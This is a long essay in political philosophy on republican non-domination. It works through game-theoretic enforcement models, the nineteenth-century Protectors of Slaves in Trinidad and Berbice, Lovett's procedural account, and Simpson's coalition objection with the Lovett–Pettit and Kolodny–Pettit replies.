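In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) show that an equilibrium can deter wrongdoing without police. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can sometimes save money by cheating one of them. Nobody can fine or imprison the seller, but buyers can refuse to deal with him for one period.

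Suppose the price is $12 and it costs the seller $7 to supply the goods properly. If he cheats one buyer, he saves $7. If only the victim then boycotts him, he loses a profit of $5 on the next sale, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott him, he loses $10, and it doesn't. These figures treat the next period's profit as being worth as much as today's. More generally, if P is the price, c is the cost and δ is the weight the seller gives to the next period's profit, it takes both buyers to deter him when

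δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

When δ is 1, the cost must be between half and two-thirds of the price, which is $6 to $8 in the example.

The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast suppose that a third party, such as village elders, a merchants' guild or a court, classifies the seller's conduct for all of them. The third party cannot punish the seller, so the buyers must do that themselves. Hadfield and Weingast think medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California had legal orders that worked without a central enforcer.

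A buyer who was not cheated gives up goods she still wants when she joins the boycott. In the model, she joins to show that she still finds the arrangement worth keeping. If she stayed out, everyone would infer that boycotts had stopped working, and the seller could then cheat her too. But this gives her a reason to join only if the rules also protect her. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules must be general, stable, independent of any one party's private reasoning, and open to complaints not previously recognised.

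This gives republicans some of what they need. The second buyer defends the first without being fond of her, so the protection does not depend on goodwill. A system that relies on A to help enforce it must also offer her something in return.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) argues that many social scientists overlook this side of law because they equate law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. The paper cites two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor and transition countries as evidence that we still don't understand how it works.

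### A ruler and two groups

Weingast applies similar reasoning to governments. He treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem that citizens find hard to solve without some central direction, because their situations differ.

A country has a ruler and two groups, farmers and merchants. A is a farmer. Each year the ruler either leaves everyone alone or seizes property from one group, and each group then decides whether to resist. He falls from power only if both do. A group that he leaves alone has an income of 10, and holding office is worth 5 to him. A successful seizure transfers 4 from the victims to the ruler. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the victims get their property back, the ruler is left with nothing, and a successor who faces the same choice replaces him.

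Suppose the ruler robs the farmers. If the farmers resist, the merchants end the year with 9 by joining them and 10 by staying out, so merchants looking only at this year would stay out. The farmers would then have 5 if they resisted alone and 6 if they gave in, so they would give in. The ruler would have 9, compared with 5 if he had robbed no one.

The merchants have more reason to help if they look further ahead. Suppose each group will defend the other only as long as neither has let the other down. Once the arrangement collapses, the ruler robs one group at random every year, and each group averages 8 instead of 10. If the merchants stay out now, they save 1 this year but lose an average of 2 in every later year. If δ is now the weight they give to each year's income relative to the year before, resisting is worthwhile when 2δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1, or when δ is greater than a third.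 If both groups are this patient and each expects the other to resist, the ruler does best to leave them alone.

The same country could also be stuck in a bad equilibrium, where neither group resists because neither expects the other to, so the ruler can rob each in turn.

Now suppose the ruler hires mercenaries with money from the merchants. The merchants can bring him down alone by refusing to pay, and nothing the farmers do affects him. He won't rob the merchants, because they would end up with 9 if they resisted and only 6 if they didn't. But he can safely rob the farmers every year, because stopping him would leave the merchants 1 worse off, and the farmers could no longer do anything for them in return.

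The farmers may still be lucky. Suppose the merchants sell most of their goods to the farmers, and so lose 2 in any year the ruler robs the farmers. If he does, the merchants will have 8 by doing nothing and 9 by bringing him down. They will therefore bring him down, and since he expects this, he leaves the farmers alone.

| Situation | Ruler | Farmers | Merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes both groups to depose the ruler, and each expects the other to resist | 5 | 10 | 10 |
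| It takes both groups, but neither expects the other to resist | 9 | 8 on average | 8 on average |
| Only the merchants' resistance matters | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Only the merchants' resistance matters, and they need the farmers' custom | 5 | 10 | 10 |

### Helping to sustain the equilibrium

Someone might object that every free citizen is protected only because people's expectations of one another happen to favour her. The police protect A's garden because of what they expect judges, ministers and voters to do, and those people act on expectations of their own. If enough of these expectations changed, A's rights would no longer protect her. It may then seem arbitrary to call her free but to call someone merely safe if a strong man's rivals happen to protect him.

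The example suggests a possible answer. The farmers have an income of 10 and keep all their property in both the first and last rows of the table. But if the merchants in the last row find customers abroad, they no longer have a reason to defend the farmers, and the farmers cannot give them one. In the first row, the merchants defend the farmers because they need the farmers to defend them, not because they want their custom, so they cannot abandon the farmers without losing their own protection. The farmers' own conduct therefore helps to sustain the equilibrium in the first row, whereas in the last row they only benefit from it.

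This difference is real, but the farmers in the first row matter to the ruler only until he can afford mercenaries. They also matter to him as a group, and A is only one farmer. If he seized her land alone, her resistance would hardly trouble him, and the other farmers might let it pass. She is secure only if they treat a wrong against one of them as a threat to them all. General laws make this easier by giving everyone the same way to recognise the wrong, which is another reason for republicans to care so much about discriminatory power.

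Helping to sustain an equilibrium is not enough for freedom, either. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant's subjects keep him in power by paying his taxes and obeying his laws. A slave's work likewise helps to sustain slavery. To be free, A must act in ways that help to sustain the *limits* on the powerful, and even then she may have little say over what those limits are. Suppose a tax law left the farmers with only 8.5 a year. They would average 8 if their alliance with the merchants collapsed, so if they cared enough about the future, they would keep defending a legal system that treated them badly. In Pettit's terms, they would have influence without much direction. Elections and contestation are meant to supply the direction by letting the farmers change the law without bringing down the system.

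The hardest cases for this answer are citizens who cannot help sustain their own protection. Someone who is gravely ill cannot join a protest, and no government has to fear her resistance. She can still bring a case and cast a vote that counts as much as anyone else's, but these powers work only because other people uphold them. If being free requires a citizen to help sustain her own protection, the ill woman is less free than her healthy neighbours, even under a perfect constitution. Republicans who want to call her equally free would have to accept that her protection can be sustained entirely by other people, as long as the rules give her an equal voice.

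## Slaves with an official protector

The gravely ill citizen can do little to uphold the laws that protect her, but she can still vote and bring a case. Slaves in Britain's Caribbean colonies had no vote and very little access to the courts. But from 1824, slaves in Trinidad had a paid official, the Protector of Slaves, who could take a master to court for them. Slaves in the colonies that became British Guiana had protectors from 1826, and the office lasted until 1834. Here A is the slave, B is her master, and C is a protector she had no part in choosing.

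On the procedural account, domination depends on whether effective rules bind the master, not on who enforces them, so a good protector should have made slaves less dominated. A perfect protector who enforced a complete set of rules might even have ended the masters' domination while the slaves were still enslaved, a conclusion few people would accept.

### An officer of the Crown

In the 1820s the British government tried to make slavery milder without abolishing it, a policy known as amelioration. Parliament launched the policy in 1823, and the government greatly expanded it in 1824 with an order for Trinidad. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, printed the draft that March. The order confirmed a town official in Port of Spain as "protector and guardian of slaves". The king set his salary and could appoint someone else.

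The protector lost his post at once if he acquired a plantation, agricultural slaves, or a mortgage on either, but he could still keep household slaves. The consolidated order of 1830, recorded in Hansard's *condition of the slaves in the west*, forbade protectors in six colonies to own any slaves, though they could hire slaves as servants if they could not find free people to do the work.

The protector's first assistants were less independent. The 1824 order appointed the commandants who kept the peace in each district, some of whom might run plantations themselves. A commandant who ran one had to send in his own punishment records along with his neighbours'.

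To make sure the protector was diligent, the government required him to swear to a written report on his cases every six months before the governor could release his salary. The governor then sent the report to London. The assistants answered to the protector, and he answered to the governor and the king's ministers, but none of them answered to the slaves.

### What masters could no longer do

The 1824 order made it illegal for masters to:

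- make slaves work for their profit between sunset on Saturday and sunrise on Monday, with exceptions for household work and the care of livestock
- carry a whip in the fields, or use one to drive people at their work
- flog women
- give a man more than 25 lashes in a day, flog him within 24 hours of his offence or while he had open wounds from an earlier flogging, or flog him without a second free person present.

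Masters also had to record punishments in a book and swear every quarter that it was accurate. An illegal flogging could bring a fine of £50 to £500, one to six months in prison, or both.

Slaves gained some legal powers of their own. They could own property and sue over it, and they could marry against a master's wishes unless he proved that the marriage would harm them. They could also buy their freedom, and appraisers would fix the price if the master refused to sell or asked too much.

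Slaves still had only a limited right to testify in court. A slave could testify only if a clergyman or licensed religious teacher certified that he understood an oath. Even then, he could not give evidence in a civil suit that directly concerned his owner, or against a white person on trial for a capital crime. The order partly made up for this in flogging cases. If a slave showed the court fresh marks and gave a consistent and probable account of them, the owner had to prove either that he was not responsible or that the punishment was lawful. The protector conducted these prosecutions and could drop one only on the governor's written orders.

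### Making a complaint

In principle, any slave could complain. In Berbice, a former Dutch colony, an official called the fiscal had long heard slaves' grievances, and the Council of Government established a protector by ordinance in 1826. *A voice for slaves* (Burnard 2018) describes women who came to the fiscal with clear expectations about what masters could fairly demand of them. The governor of Demerara reported in 1824 that many slaves there closely followed discussion of them in Parliament and the newspapers.

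Reaching the protector was harder. McMillan's *They are ultimately to feel the benefit of change* (2023) describes journeys along rivers, over hills and through thick forest, sometimes at night. Complainants risked violence from their masters and could go to prison for travelling without a pass. The protector could also turn away a slave without a pass, which had to come from her master or manager. She therefore needed permission from the man she wanted to complain about, or from someone who worked for him.

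Earl Bathurst, the minister responsible for the colonies, had seen part of the problem. He feared that slaves would make frivolous accusations if the protector toured the plantations, but also that a harsh master might terrify them into silence if they could complain only during such visits.

In 1832 a woman called Allee went to the protector in Berbice without a pass. She had a six-month-old baby and said she had been punished for planting fewer canes than the rest of her gang. He dismissed her complaint almost immediately and told her to work harder. The following year, a man called Hope walked over seventy miles to complain that his manager had locked him up overnight for not finishing his work while he was ill. The same protector dismissed his complaint. A doctor had declared Hope fit, and the protector added that anyone who could walk seventy miles could do his work.

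McMillan examined 142 complaints connected with health:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The protector dismissed the complaint | 107 | 75% |
| The master was fined, indicted or referred to a higher authority | 21 | 15% |
| No recorded outcome | 14 | 10% |

Fines were usually about £10. The sample covers only one kind of complaint, and the categories are rough, since some protectors investigated a complaint and reprimanded the owner before dismissing it. The 1830 order barred protectors from deciding complaints as magistrates, but a protector who declined to pursue a complaint had in effect decided it. Outcomes depended a good deal on the protector. One in Demerara dismissed complaints without visiting the plantations, while his successor seemed quicker to fine owners.

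The 15% figure does not measure how likely a master who broke the law was to be punished, because it leaves out illegal acts that nobody reported and includes many complaints about things the law allowed. Sick and pregnant women and new mothers most often asked for lighter work, and the law did not clearly define how much work a master could demand from them.

A protector can fail slaves either by not enforcing the rules or by having too few rules to enforce. Suppose a master wants to order ten floggings in a year and the law forbids four of them. If the protector prevents three of those four, seven will take place. Even if the protector prevented all four, the six legal floggings would still take place.

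### The Roman claim to freedom

Roman law also made some people rely on a third party to go to court. If someone held a free person as a slave, the victim could not sue for freedom in his own name, because a slave had no standing and his status was in dispute. A free man, called an *adsertor in libertatem*, had to bring the claim for him. The emperor Justinian abolished this requirement in the sixth century.

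A willing representative was not always enough. In Livy's story, the magistrate Appius Claudius desires Verginia, a free-born girl, so he has one of his dependants claim her as a slave and then hears the case himself. Her family speak up for her, but they cannot win with Appius as judge, and her father kills her rather than give her up.

When an *adsertor* succeeded, the court recognised the person as free, and she could then sue for herself. But an *adsertor* could help only people who were already entitled to freedom. The Protector of Slaves could help people whom the law counted as slaves, though most of what he could win for them was better treatment within slavery.

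### Lovett's procedural account

Lovett set out his account most fully in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). In *Lovett’s Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton summarises the conditions under which one person dominates another.

First, the two must be in a social relationship, in which the best thing for each to do depends on what the other does or is likely to do. Someone buying a newspaper at a busy station has no such relationship with the seller, because neither rudeness nor flattery will change the price. Second, the weaker person must be dependent, meaning that she would lose a lot by leaving the relationship. Third, the stronger person's power must be arbitrary, which for Lovett means that it is not effectively constrained by "rules, procedures, or goals" that are common knowledge to everyone concerned.

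Cotton objects that the first condition excludes too much. If a factory owner pollutes a farm and nothing the farmer does could persuade or force him to stop, the condition implies that they are not in a social relationship, so the owner cannot be dominating the farmer. By the same reasoning, a master would not dominate his slave if he were so indifferent that nothing she did could affect how he treated her. If a protector then gave her a way to influence him, he could start to dominate her. Real masters did respond to what their slaves did, so this is mainly a problem for the definition.

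The third condition matters most for the Protector of Slaves. It mentions rules that constrain B, but does not require A to make or enforce them. The argument for leaving A out is that a master's power is so oppressive because his slave must keep guessing what he wants and trying to please him. If a rule really binds him, she no longer has to do that in the matters it covers, even if the rule came from a king she has never met.

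Domination comes in degrees, because rules can cover more or less of what a master does and can be more or less effective. A man whose master can flog him as much as he likes is more dominated than one whose master must stop at 25 lashes. The second man would be less dominated still if the law listed every offence punishable by flogging and a magistrate had to confirm that he had committed one. The 1824 order limited how severely a master could flog men but did not list the offences for which he could do it.

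On this account, the protector reduced domination somewhat. The rules against flogging were public, slaves knew about them, and masters who broke them were sometimes punished. But each master still decided what his slaves would do all day and which faults to punish. Cotton makes a similar point about partly regulated slavery in general. Even when the law bans certain punishments, a master's private will still determines the purposes for which he uses his slaves. He might give a slave an easy job that many free people would envy, or hurt him for pleasure in some way the law did not forbid.

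Effective rules remain central to Lovett's view in *The Well-Ordered Republic*, despite that book's change of vocabulary.

### Slavery that follows the rules

If the British government had kept adding rules until masters had no discretion left, a code would have fixed each slave's work, hours, food and punishments, and incorruptible inspectors would have enforced it. A master would have become something like a minor official, unable to be either crueller or kinder than the code allowed. The slaves would still have been unable to leave, and would still have worked all their lives for someone else's profit.

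Racial segregation gives a more realistic example. Suppose a law assigns black and white passengers to separate railway carriages, and binds the company and its conductors as strictly as the passengers. A black passenger knows where she must sit. She has no reason to flatter the conductor, because he couldn't move her to another carriage even if he wanted to.

If power dominates only when rules fail to constrain it, neither the master nor the conductor seems to dominate anyone. Critics regard this as a decisive objection to the procedural account, because a theory of domination ought to condemn slavery and segregation.

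Lovett largely accepts the implication. Domination is not the only thing that can be wrong with a society, and people who once lived at someone's mercy gain something real when they come to live under fixed rules. We can call strict segregation a terrible wrong without calling it domination.

That answer is partly convincing. A slave who no longer has to fear her master's temper is better off in a way that republicans should care about, even if she is still a slave. Defenders of the procedural account can also condemn actual systems of slavery and segregation, because these left masters, policemen and mobs a great deal of discretion.

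But the answer is awkward for the 2010 book, which, as Cotton explains, treats justice as a matter of minimising domination. If a strict racial code involves no domination, it is hard to see how the code could be unjust under that theory. Cotton argues more generally that law can take many forms with very different effects on the disadvantaged, so we need other values, such as equality, to choose between them.

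Another possible reply is that someone must have written the code, and if the legislators can change it whenever they like, they hold arbitrary power over the slaves even though the masters do not. This reply moves the problem to the legislature without solving it, because a parliament elected only by masters could scrupulously follow its own published procedures every time it made life worse for the slaves.

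### The control account's verdict

The control account easily explains why the slaves are dominated. They have no share in control over the code, so whoever makes it dominates them, no matter how carefully everyone follows it.

Its verdict on the real protector is similar. The slaves did not choose him or decide which rules he would enforce, and the rules sometimes served the government's purposes better than theirs. The 1824 order included a plan to abolish Sunday markets, where slaves sold their produce, to make room for religious instruction. The 1830 order abolished them and required governors to choose another market day. If slaves had written the rules, they might at least have kept the Sunday markets until they had a replacement.

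The protection also depended on good behaviour. In March 1824, when some slaves believed that the king had ordered their emancipation and there had been unrest, he issued a proclamation declaring that slaves would be "undeserving of our protection" if they failed to obey the law and their masters. The order contained no such condition, but a slave who heard the proclamation had reason to think that she might lose the king's help against her master if she defied him. Robust protection is supposed to hold even if A's wishes change.

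Still, the control account should not treat the protector as worthless. Lovett and Pettit say that slave masters in the American South faced limited controls but still dominated their slaves, because they kept considerable discretion to use or threaten violence. The controls may still have made a difference. Like the guard who held off the giant, a law that stops a master from flogging a woman reduces his power over her, even if it does not make her free.

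### Speaking for someone who cannot

The objection so far has been that someone else was acting for the slaves. But some people cannot act for themselves, and we do not usually think a representative wrongs them by acting for them.

Suppose a ten-year-old girl inherits a house. Her uncle, who looks after her, wants to sell it and spend the money on himself. She can't bring a case, so a court appoints a guardian to bring one for her, and the judge blocks the sale. In one sense, the uncle's decision was successfully contested, but not by the girl. If she had told the guardian to let her uncle have the money because he had promised her a pony, the guardian would have been right to ignore her.

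An adult's lawyer is different, because his client can instruct and dismiss him. When he challenges a decision, she is challenging it through him. The same would be true of any other representative she could direct, including an AI system. A person who expects to develop dementia can achieve something similar by choosing in advance who will act for her and what they should aim for. Like Andrea, who told Bob not to return the key to her drinks cupboard, she is bound by her own decision, whereas a young child has made no such decision.

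Republicans therefore need to say something different about children. In *Child-Rearing with Minimal Domination* (2021), the philosopher Anca Gheaus starts from the view that power dominates people when it fails to track their interests. She argues that parenting as we know it dominates children, because parents have so much power and the standards for becoming and remaining a parent are so low. She doesn't think we could remove this domination completely without losing something valuable, so she concludes that republicans should aim to minimise it.

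On an interest-based view, the girl's guardian helps because he makes it harder for her uncle to act against her interests, and a court that can replace the guardian makes it harder for him to do so. The control account can allow that both reduce domination, but it has more trouble explaining what would end it, since nobody can give a young child enough control over the adults who look after her. Its defenders could reply that freedom from domination is an ideal for people who can share in control, and that children are owed good care and an upbringing that prepares them for it.

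That reply cannot justify the Protector of Slaves. The 1824 order required him to act in court in whatever way was "most conducive to the benefit and advantage" of the slave, much as a guardian should act for a child. But a child needs a guardian because of immaturity, and the complainants were adults who knew the law and could explain what they wanted. They needed a protector mainly because the law did not let them testify against their owners, travel without a pass or vote, and lawmakers could have removed those restrictions.

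Unlike a master's authority over a slave, a guardian's authority also has a set end. When the girl grows up, she can manage her own property, and in many legal systems she can demand an account of what her guardian did with it. A sensible guardian knows this and has a reason to treat her well now, which gives her some influence over him while she is still a child.

Someone with a severe and permanent intellectual disability may never reach that point either. If she can never direct a representative, others can at most watch the representative closely, give several people the power to challenge him, and take her wishes seriously where she can express them. These measures could greatly reduce domination, but on the control account they would not make her free in the way an ordinary citizen can be. Some republicans may take that as a reason to reject the account.

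### Ending a master's power without ending slavery

Under the 1824 order, a man convicted twice of cruel or unlawful punishment lost all his slaves and could never own slaves again. The slaves became the property of the king, so they lost a particular master without becoming free.

A slave who had saved enough money could start the process of buying her freedom herself, and her master could not prevent it by refusing to sell. She still needed the protector to apply to the chief judge, but the purchase made her free, in the words of the order, "to all intents and purposes". Of the powers the order gave slaves, this came closest to control over their own protection, though only those with money could use it.

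Even then, she would not have been free under the control account, because free people in Trinidad had no elected assembly through which to control the government. McMillan thinks this was one reason Britain found it easier to impose amelioration there than in Jamaica or Barbados, where colonial assemblies gave the planters more power to resist it. The masters held political control in those islands, and giving them more of it meant less protection for their slaves.

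## Three masters, none strong enough to act alone

In Trinidad, an official from outside the plantation restrained the masters, but masters can also restrain one another. Suppose a slave has three masters, and it takes two of them to overpower him. At least two refuse, so nobody harms him. A master who refuses is a third party who keeps the others from harming him, but she could also help to harm him if she changed her mind.

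Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses two versions of this case to argue that nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. People who could not interfere with someone separately may be able to do so as a coalition, and anyone who lives among other people is surrounded by possible coalitions. Dowding (2011) had already raised a similar difficulty in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* and named it the coalition problem. List and Valentini (2016) made related points in *Freedom as Independence*.

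### One hostile master, or none

In the first version, Master 1 wants to attack the slave, but Masters 2 and 3 are benevolent and refuse to help her. In the second version, all three are benevolent.

Simpson thinks the first version is easy. If either Master 2 or Master 3 changed her mind, an attack would follow, so each of them dominates the slave. Master 1 is the only one who already wishes him harm, but she does not dominate him, because nothing she could decide would bring about an attack.

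Master 2's refusal counts as an external check on Master 1, because it doesn't depend on Master 1's conscience. But the same refusal is only self-restraint on Master 2's part, and republicans don't count self-restraint as protection. So the slave is under the other two masters' power instead of Master 1's.

The second version is harder because two masters, not just one, would have to turn against the slave to put him in danger. Simpson argues that the masters still dominate him, partly because he would still be wise to flatter them. He depends on their goodwill, and republicans say that a free person has no need to flatter the powerful.

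His other reason comes from rural India. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits, members of the castes once called untouchable, for drawing water from wells that the upper castes also used. Simpson imagines a strong young Dalit with a knife who could fight off any one attacker. If an angry Brahmin at the well looks for help attacking him, the Dalit depends on every bystander to refuse. Simpson then supposes that everyone in the village comes to reject the caste system, and the Dalit pumps his water without thinking of danger. Only their new convictions restrain the villagers, and they could abandon these as easily as a kind master could abandon her kindness. Simpson argues that if kindness does not make the master's slave free, the villagers' convictions do not make the Dalit free.

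### The two tests

The Can Do test checks whether B dominates A by supposing that B wills to interfere with A while everything else, including what everyone else wills, stays fixed as far as possible. If B then interferes, B has the power to do so and dominates A. Otherwise, B does not dominate A. Simpson takes the test from Niko Kolodny, who proposed it as what republicans ought to have in mind, without endorsing it.

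In the first version of the case, if Master 2 turns hostile while the others stay as they are, she and Master 1 attack the slave together. Master 2 therefore dominates him, and so does Master 3, for the same reason. Master 1 fails to interfere however much she wants to, because the other two keep refusing to help. In the second version, any master who turns hostile gets no help from the others, so none of them dominates him.

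The test holds other people's wills fixed because, if it allowed the police to change their minds at the same moment as a violent neighbour, nobody could ever count on the police for protection. By this test, the hostile giant doesn't dominate the villagers as long as the guard will reliably stop him, even if the guard's motives are bad and the villagers have no say over the guard. But if the guard joined the giant, the attack would succeed, so the guard is in the same position as Master 2.

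Simpson objects that the test overlooks powers that people hold only together. Holidaymakers on a beach might be able to save a swimmer by forming a human chain, though none of them could reach him alone. If someone on the beach shouted "Can we save him?", it would be wrong to answer no on the grounds that each of them has only the power to link arms and nobody has the power to save him until the chain exists. Simpson also imagines a nuclear weapon that three officials can launch only by turning their keys at exactly the same time, so that none of them can wait to see what the others do. The three have the power to launch it together, though no one of them has that power at any point.

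Simpson therefore adds a Can Do Together test. A group of people who could coordinate has the power to interfere with A if they would interfere when every member willed to do so by coordinating and the wills of everyone outside the group stayed fixed. People coordinate, in his sense, when they form a joint intention and each works out what to do as a member of the team.

| Case | Who dominates on the Can Do test | Who dominates on the Can Do Together test |
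|---|---|---|
| Master 1 hostile, Masters 2 and 3 benevolent | Master 2 and Master 3, each on her own | Any two masters, as a group |
| All three benevolent | Nobody | Any two masters, as a group |

The second row is in dispute. Republicans could accept the left-hand verdict and say that only a single agent, whether a person or an organisation, can dominate anyone. Simpson thinks this would be arbitrary, because an attack by several people is at least as bad as an attack by one. Republicans also say the power to interfere matters even when its use is unlikely, so a group's power should matter even if the group is less likely to attack than an individual.

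### The dilemma

Republicans also have their own reason to believe that people hold some powers only together. On their view, the people must be able to resist a government that ignores the constitution, and no citizen can do that alone. No individual citizen would have power over the state under the Can Do test, except in the rare case where so many had already risen up that one more would make the resistance succeed.

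Simpson builds his dilemma on this. If being able to act together is not enough to give people a power, then the three benevolent masters do not dominate the slave, but the people cannot control the state either, so the state dominates everyone. If it is enough, then the people can control the state, but they could also turn on any one of their number, so every citizen is still unfree.

This objection goes further than the one from the gentle giant. Republicans can hope for a world without giants, or for a state strong enough to restrain one. But only other people can protect a person from other people, and her protectors could gang up on her too. Kings and generals also face this danger, and so would members of a society of saints, since only the saints' goodness would stop them from ganging up on one of their own.

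Giving the slave an equal say in whatever the masters do together would not help. A gang member may have as much influence over the gang as anyone else and still not control what it does to him when it attacks him. He also has that influence only because the others, who may be stronger or more persuasive, let him have it. An equal say would not be enough on the control account either.

Protection would be different if it did not depend on anyone's will. People disapprove of bullies without deciding to, and bullies dislike being disapproved of, so social norms might protect the weak automatically. Simpson replies that disapproval stops only some thefts and fewer murders, and that a reliable norm needs people willing to punish offenders. He adds that machines might protect someone unintentionally.

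Republicans might concede that groups dominate people but say that this hardly matters. Simpson thinks this view reflects life in a prosperous, stable country, where people rarely see a crowd act on its own initiative. He wrote the paper in Ahmedabad, a city still affected by anti-Muslim riots from years earlier.

### Freedom and other people's virtue

Simpson concludes that republicans have defined freedom wrongly by refusing to count anyone's self-restraint as protection, not that freedom is impossible. If no institution can stop every group that might attack a person, and people are often tempted to harm one another, then her freedom depends partly on others having enough sympathy or moral commitment not to harm her, which he calls civic virtue.

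Quentin Skinner has described two traditions about what keeps a government healthy. One, whose greatest exponent was Hume, relies on strong institutions. The other, which includes Machiavelli and Montesquieu, holds that even the best institutions fail when the people running them are corrupt. Simpson places the older republicans in the second tradition and argues that the modern theory belongs in the first, whatever its defenders say about good citizenship. If A's freedom must not depend on anyone's goodwill, as the modern theory requires, then virtue can at most be useful, whereas Simpson thinks it is necessary.

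It is hard to deny that A's safety depends on there being enough decent people, but less clear that this makes them her masters. To show that it does, Simpson needs the claim that a group has the power to interfere with A whenever its members would succeed if they all tried.

### When a group is able to act

Lovett and Pettit dispute that claim. They agree that domination would be inescapable if every potential team, meaning any set of people who might come to act together, had the power to interfere. But they deny that most such sets can do anything.

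Suppose A jogs through the park near her home every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully, but one alone would fail, because she could escape and report him. Lovett and Pettit then take two of the neighbours at random and suppose, to make things as favourable as possible to Simpson, that both want to attack A and would gladly do it together. They say that the two still lack the ability, because an attack requires three things:

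1. Each must want the two of them to attack her.
2. They must have common awareness of this, which means that each knows what the other wants, knows that the other knows, and so on.
3. They must also have common awareness of a plan, such as a time and a place on A's route where they will meet.

Two strangers who both want to attack a jogger will normally satisfy only the first condition. Neither can easily find out what the other wants, because in a reasonably healthy society anyone who suggests such an attack risks becoming an outcast. If they did find each other and agree on a plan, they would be a gang, and A would need the law to protect her from it.

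A group can also be dangerous before its members want to do harm. Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if its members, were they to form a shared wish to interfere, would all be aware of that wish and of a way to act on it. Being aware of a way to get together and make a plan is enough. A capable team lacks only the wish to interfere, so it dominates A as a kind master does.

Their other example is a café. The customers in an ordinary café could throw A out if they all suddenly decided to, but they cannot organise this, and she has no reason to fear them. Now suppose A is an African American who enters a café in a southern US state in the early twentieth century, and all the customers are white. They all know that if one of them tells her to leave, nobody will object, and that if she refuses, the others will help to force her out. These customers dominate her even if they let her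 drink her coffee in peace.

The contrast between the cafés is the best argument on the republican side. The customers in both may be equally numerous and strong, and equally peaceful on a given morning. Simpson's test gives the same result for both cafés, provided the customers could coordinate at all. On Lovett and Pettit's view, only the customers in the second café dominate anyone, and A is in fact much worse off there.

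Their treatment of the jogger is less secure. Her two ill-disposed neighbours stay silent because they expect other people to be appalled. If enough of the neighbourhood stopped being appalled, that barrier would disappear. Lovett and Pettit can rightly say that other people's disapproval is an external check on these two, as the prospect of ostracism can be for the rich. But the jogger's freedom then rests on the decency of her other neighbours, which is close to what Simpson says about virtue. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Tom Simpson* page lists his 2019 rejoinder to them, *Freedom and Trust*.

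### Whether the people could turn on one person

The same analysis gives republicans an answer to the dilemma, because a group may be able to do one thing but not another. Citizens may all know that anyone who resists an unconstitutional government will find support, without expecting the same for someone who attacks a person picked at random. Lovett and Pettit also argue that readiness to resist such a government makes readiness to join such an attack less likely. Where people are organised to defend the constitution and believe in its norms, someone who tried to raise a mob against a fellow citizen would probably meet condemnation and resistance.

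This shows that Simpson's argument fails. The people's ability to control the state doesn't imply that they can gang up on anyone they like, so republican freedom is at least possible.

But the argument covers only randomly chosen individuals, and mobs seldom choose their victims at random. The white customers in the segregated café might have been unable to act together against one another and still have known how to act together against her. A majority can be ready both to resist a tyrant and to persecute a minority. Simpson's conclusion may be true for members of that minority, but it would be a fact about their society, not about society in general.

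Lovett and Pettit think governments can address this by making it harder for people to combine against others. They quote Simpson's own remark that it is "a triumph of governance" when such violence becomes unlikely. Simpson would answer that, on the republican view, making the violence unlikely does not reduce the domination. Lovett and Pettit can reply that good government also removes the shared expectations the group needs in order to act.

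### Three masters who know one another

Lovett and Pettit say that Simpson's description of three masters who share a slave leaves out whether the masters know one another's wishes and have a way to act on them. The masters dominate the slave only if both are true, since that would make them a capable team.

Lovett and Pettit concede, however, that with so few people involved, any two of the masters might very easily become able to act together, and that the slave's defiance might prompt them to do so. He may therefore have good reason to fear them and defer to them. Lovett and Pettit deny that this makes him fail the eyeball test, because he fears that the masters will *acquire* a power, and the test concerns only fear of a power that someone already has.

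That answer preserves the definition but does little for the slave. The masters may never discuss beating him if he keeps quiet, but if he speaks his mind, they may talk to each other and then beat him. Lovett and Pettit themselves require protection to hold even if A comes to want something different, and the slave would not stay safe if he came to want to be defiant.

The republicans may not need the concession. They define a team as capable if its members would know how to get together and make a plan. Three people who own the same slave presumably know where to find one another, and in the first version Master 1 has already asked the other two to join her. So by the republicans' own standard, the masters probably do dominate the slave in both versions. Simpson is wrong to think that everyone else's situation is like the slave's, though he is right about the example itself.

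It also matters that he calls the man a slave. If the three were instead neighbours who each owned a third of a road and had never thought of attacking the person living at the end of it, the case for domination would look much weaker, although the strength of each party could be the same.

The disagreement about who must hold the check hardly affects this case. On the control account, the slave lacks control over the masters, and on the procedural account, no effective rules bind them. But on both accounts, domination depends on whether something suitably constrains a power to interfere, and people who form only a potential team may not have such a power. A republican of either kind has to decide first whether the masters together count as a B with that power.

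### Possible for someone, or merely possible

Kolodny presses the objection again in *The Pecking Order*. Republicans hold that any will can dominate, including a group's, and that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. He thinks these commitments together "close off all avenues of escape". If every other person and organisation willed to encroach on A, they would surely succeed, so on the republican view they dominate her.

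In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. On Pettit's view, A is dominated if it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with her, as it is for a kind master. She is not dominated merely because it is possible *that* an agent able to interfere with her will come to exist.

Pettit applies this even to people who would all be happy to attack A together and are strong enough to do it, but do not know that they are. He says they have the material means but not yet the power. Kolodny had anticipated this and objected that ignorance hardly looks like the kind of external constraint that should satisfy a republican, and that people who have the means to do something are likely to find out that they do. Pettit thinks the first objection is irrelevant, since he is not claiming that ignorance constrains an agent who has the power. He grants the second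 point, but takes it to show only that domination is likely to arise.

It follows that someone could make the jogger unfree by publishing a list of the neighbours who would like to attack her, even if nobody on the list became stronger or more hostile. This seems right, though it sounds odd at first. The list would let her enemies find each other and act together, which they could not do before, and she would have good reason to object to it.

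Pettit also offers a new explanation of why the people do not dominate each citizen. He distinguishes collectives that can make plans for whatever comes up from teams that only follow plans they already have. A local council that tries to reduce public dangers can work out what to do about roads, schools or beaches. The lifesavers it hires have ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current. Such teams can still dominate people within the limits of their plans, as the lifesavers would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Pettit argues that the people are a team of this kind, with procedures for electing representatives and challenging the government but none for attacking a particular citizen.

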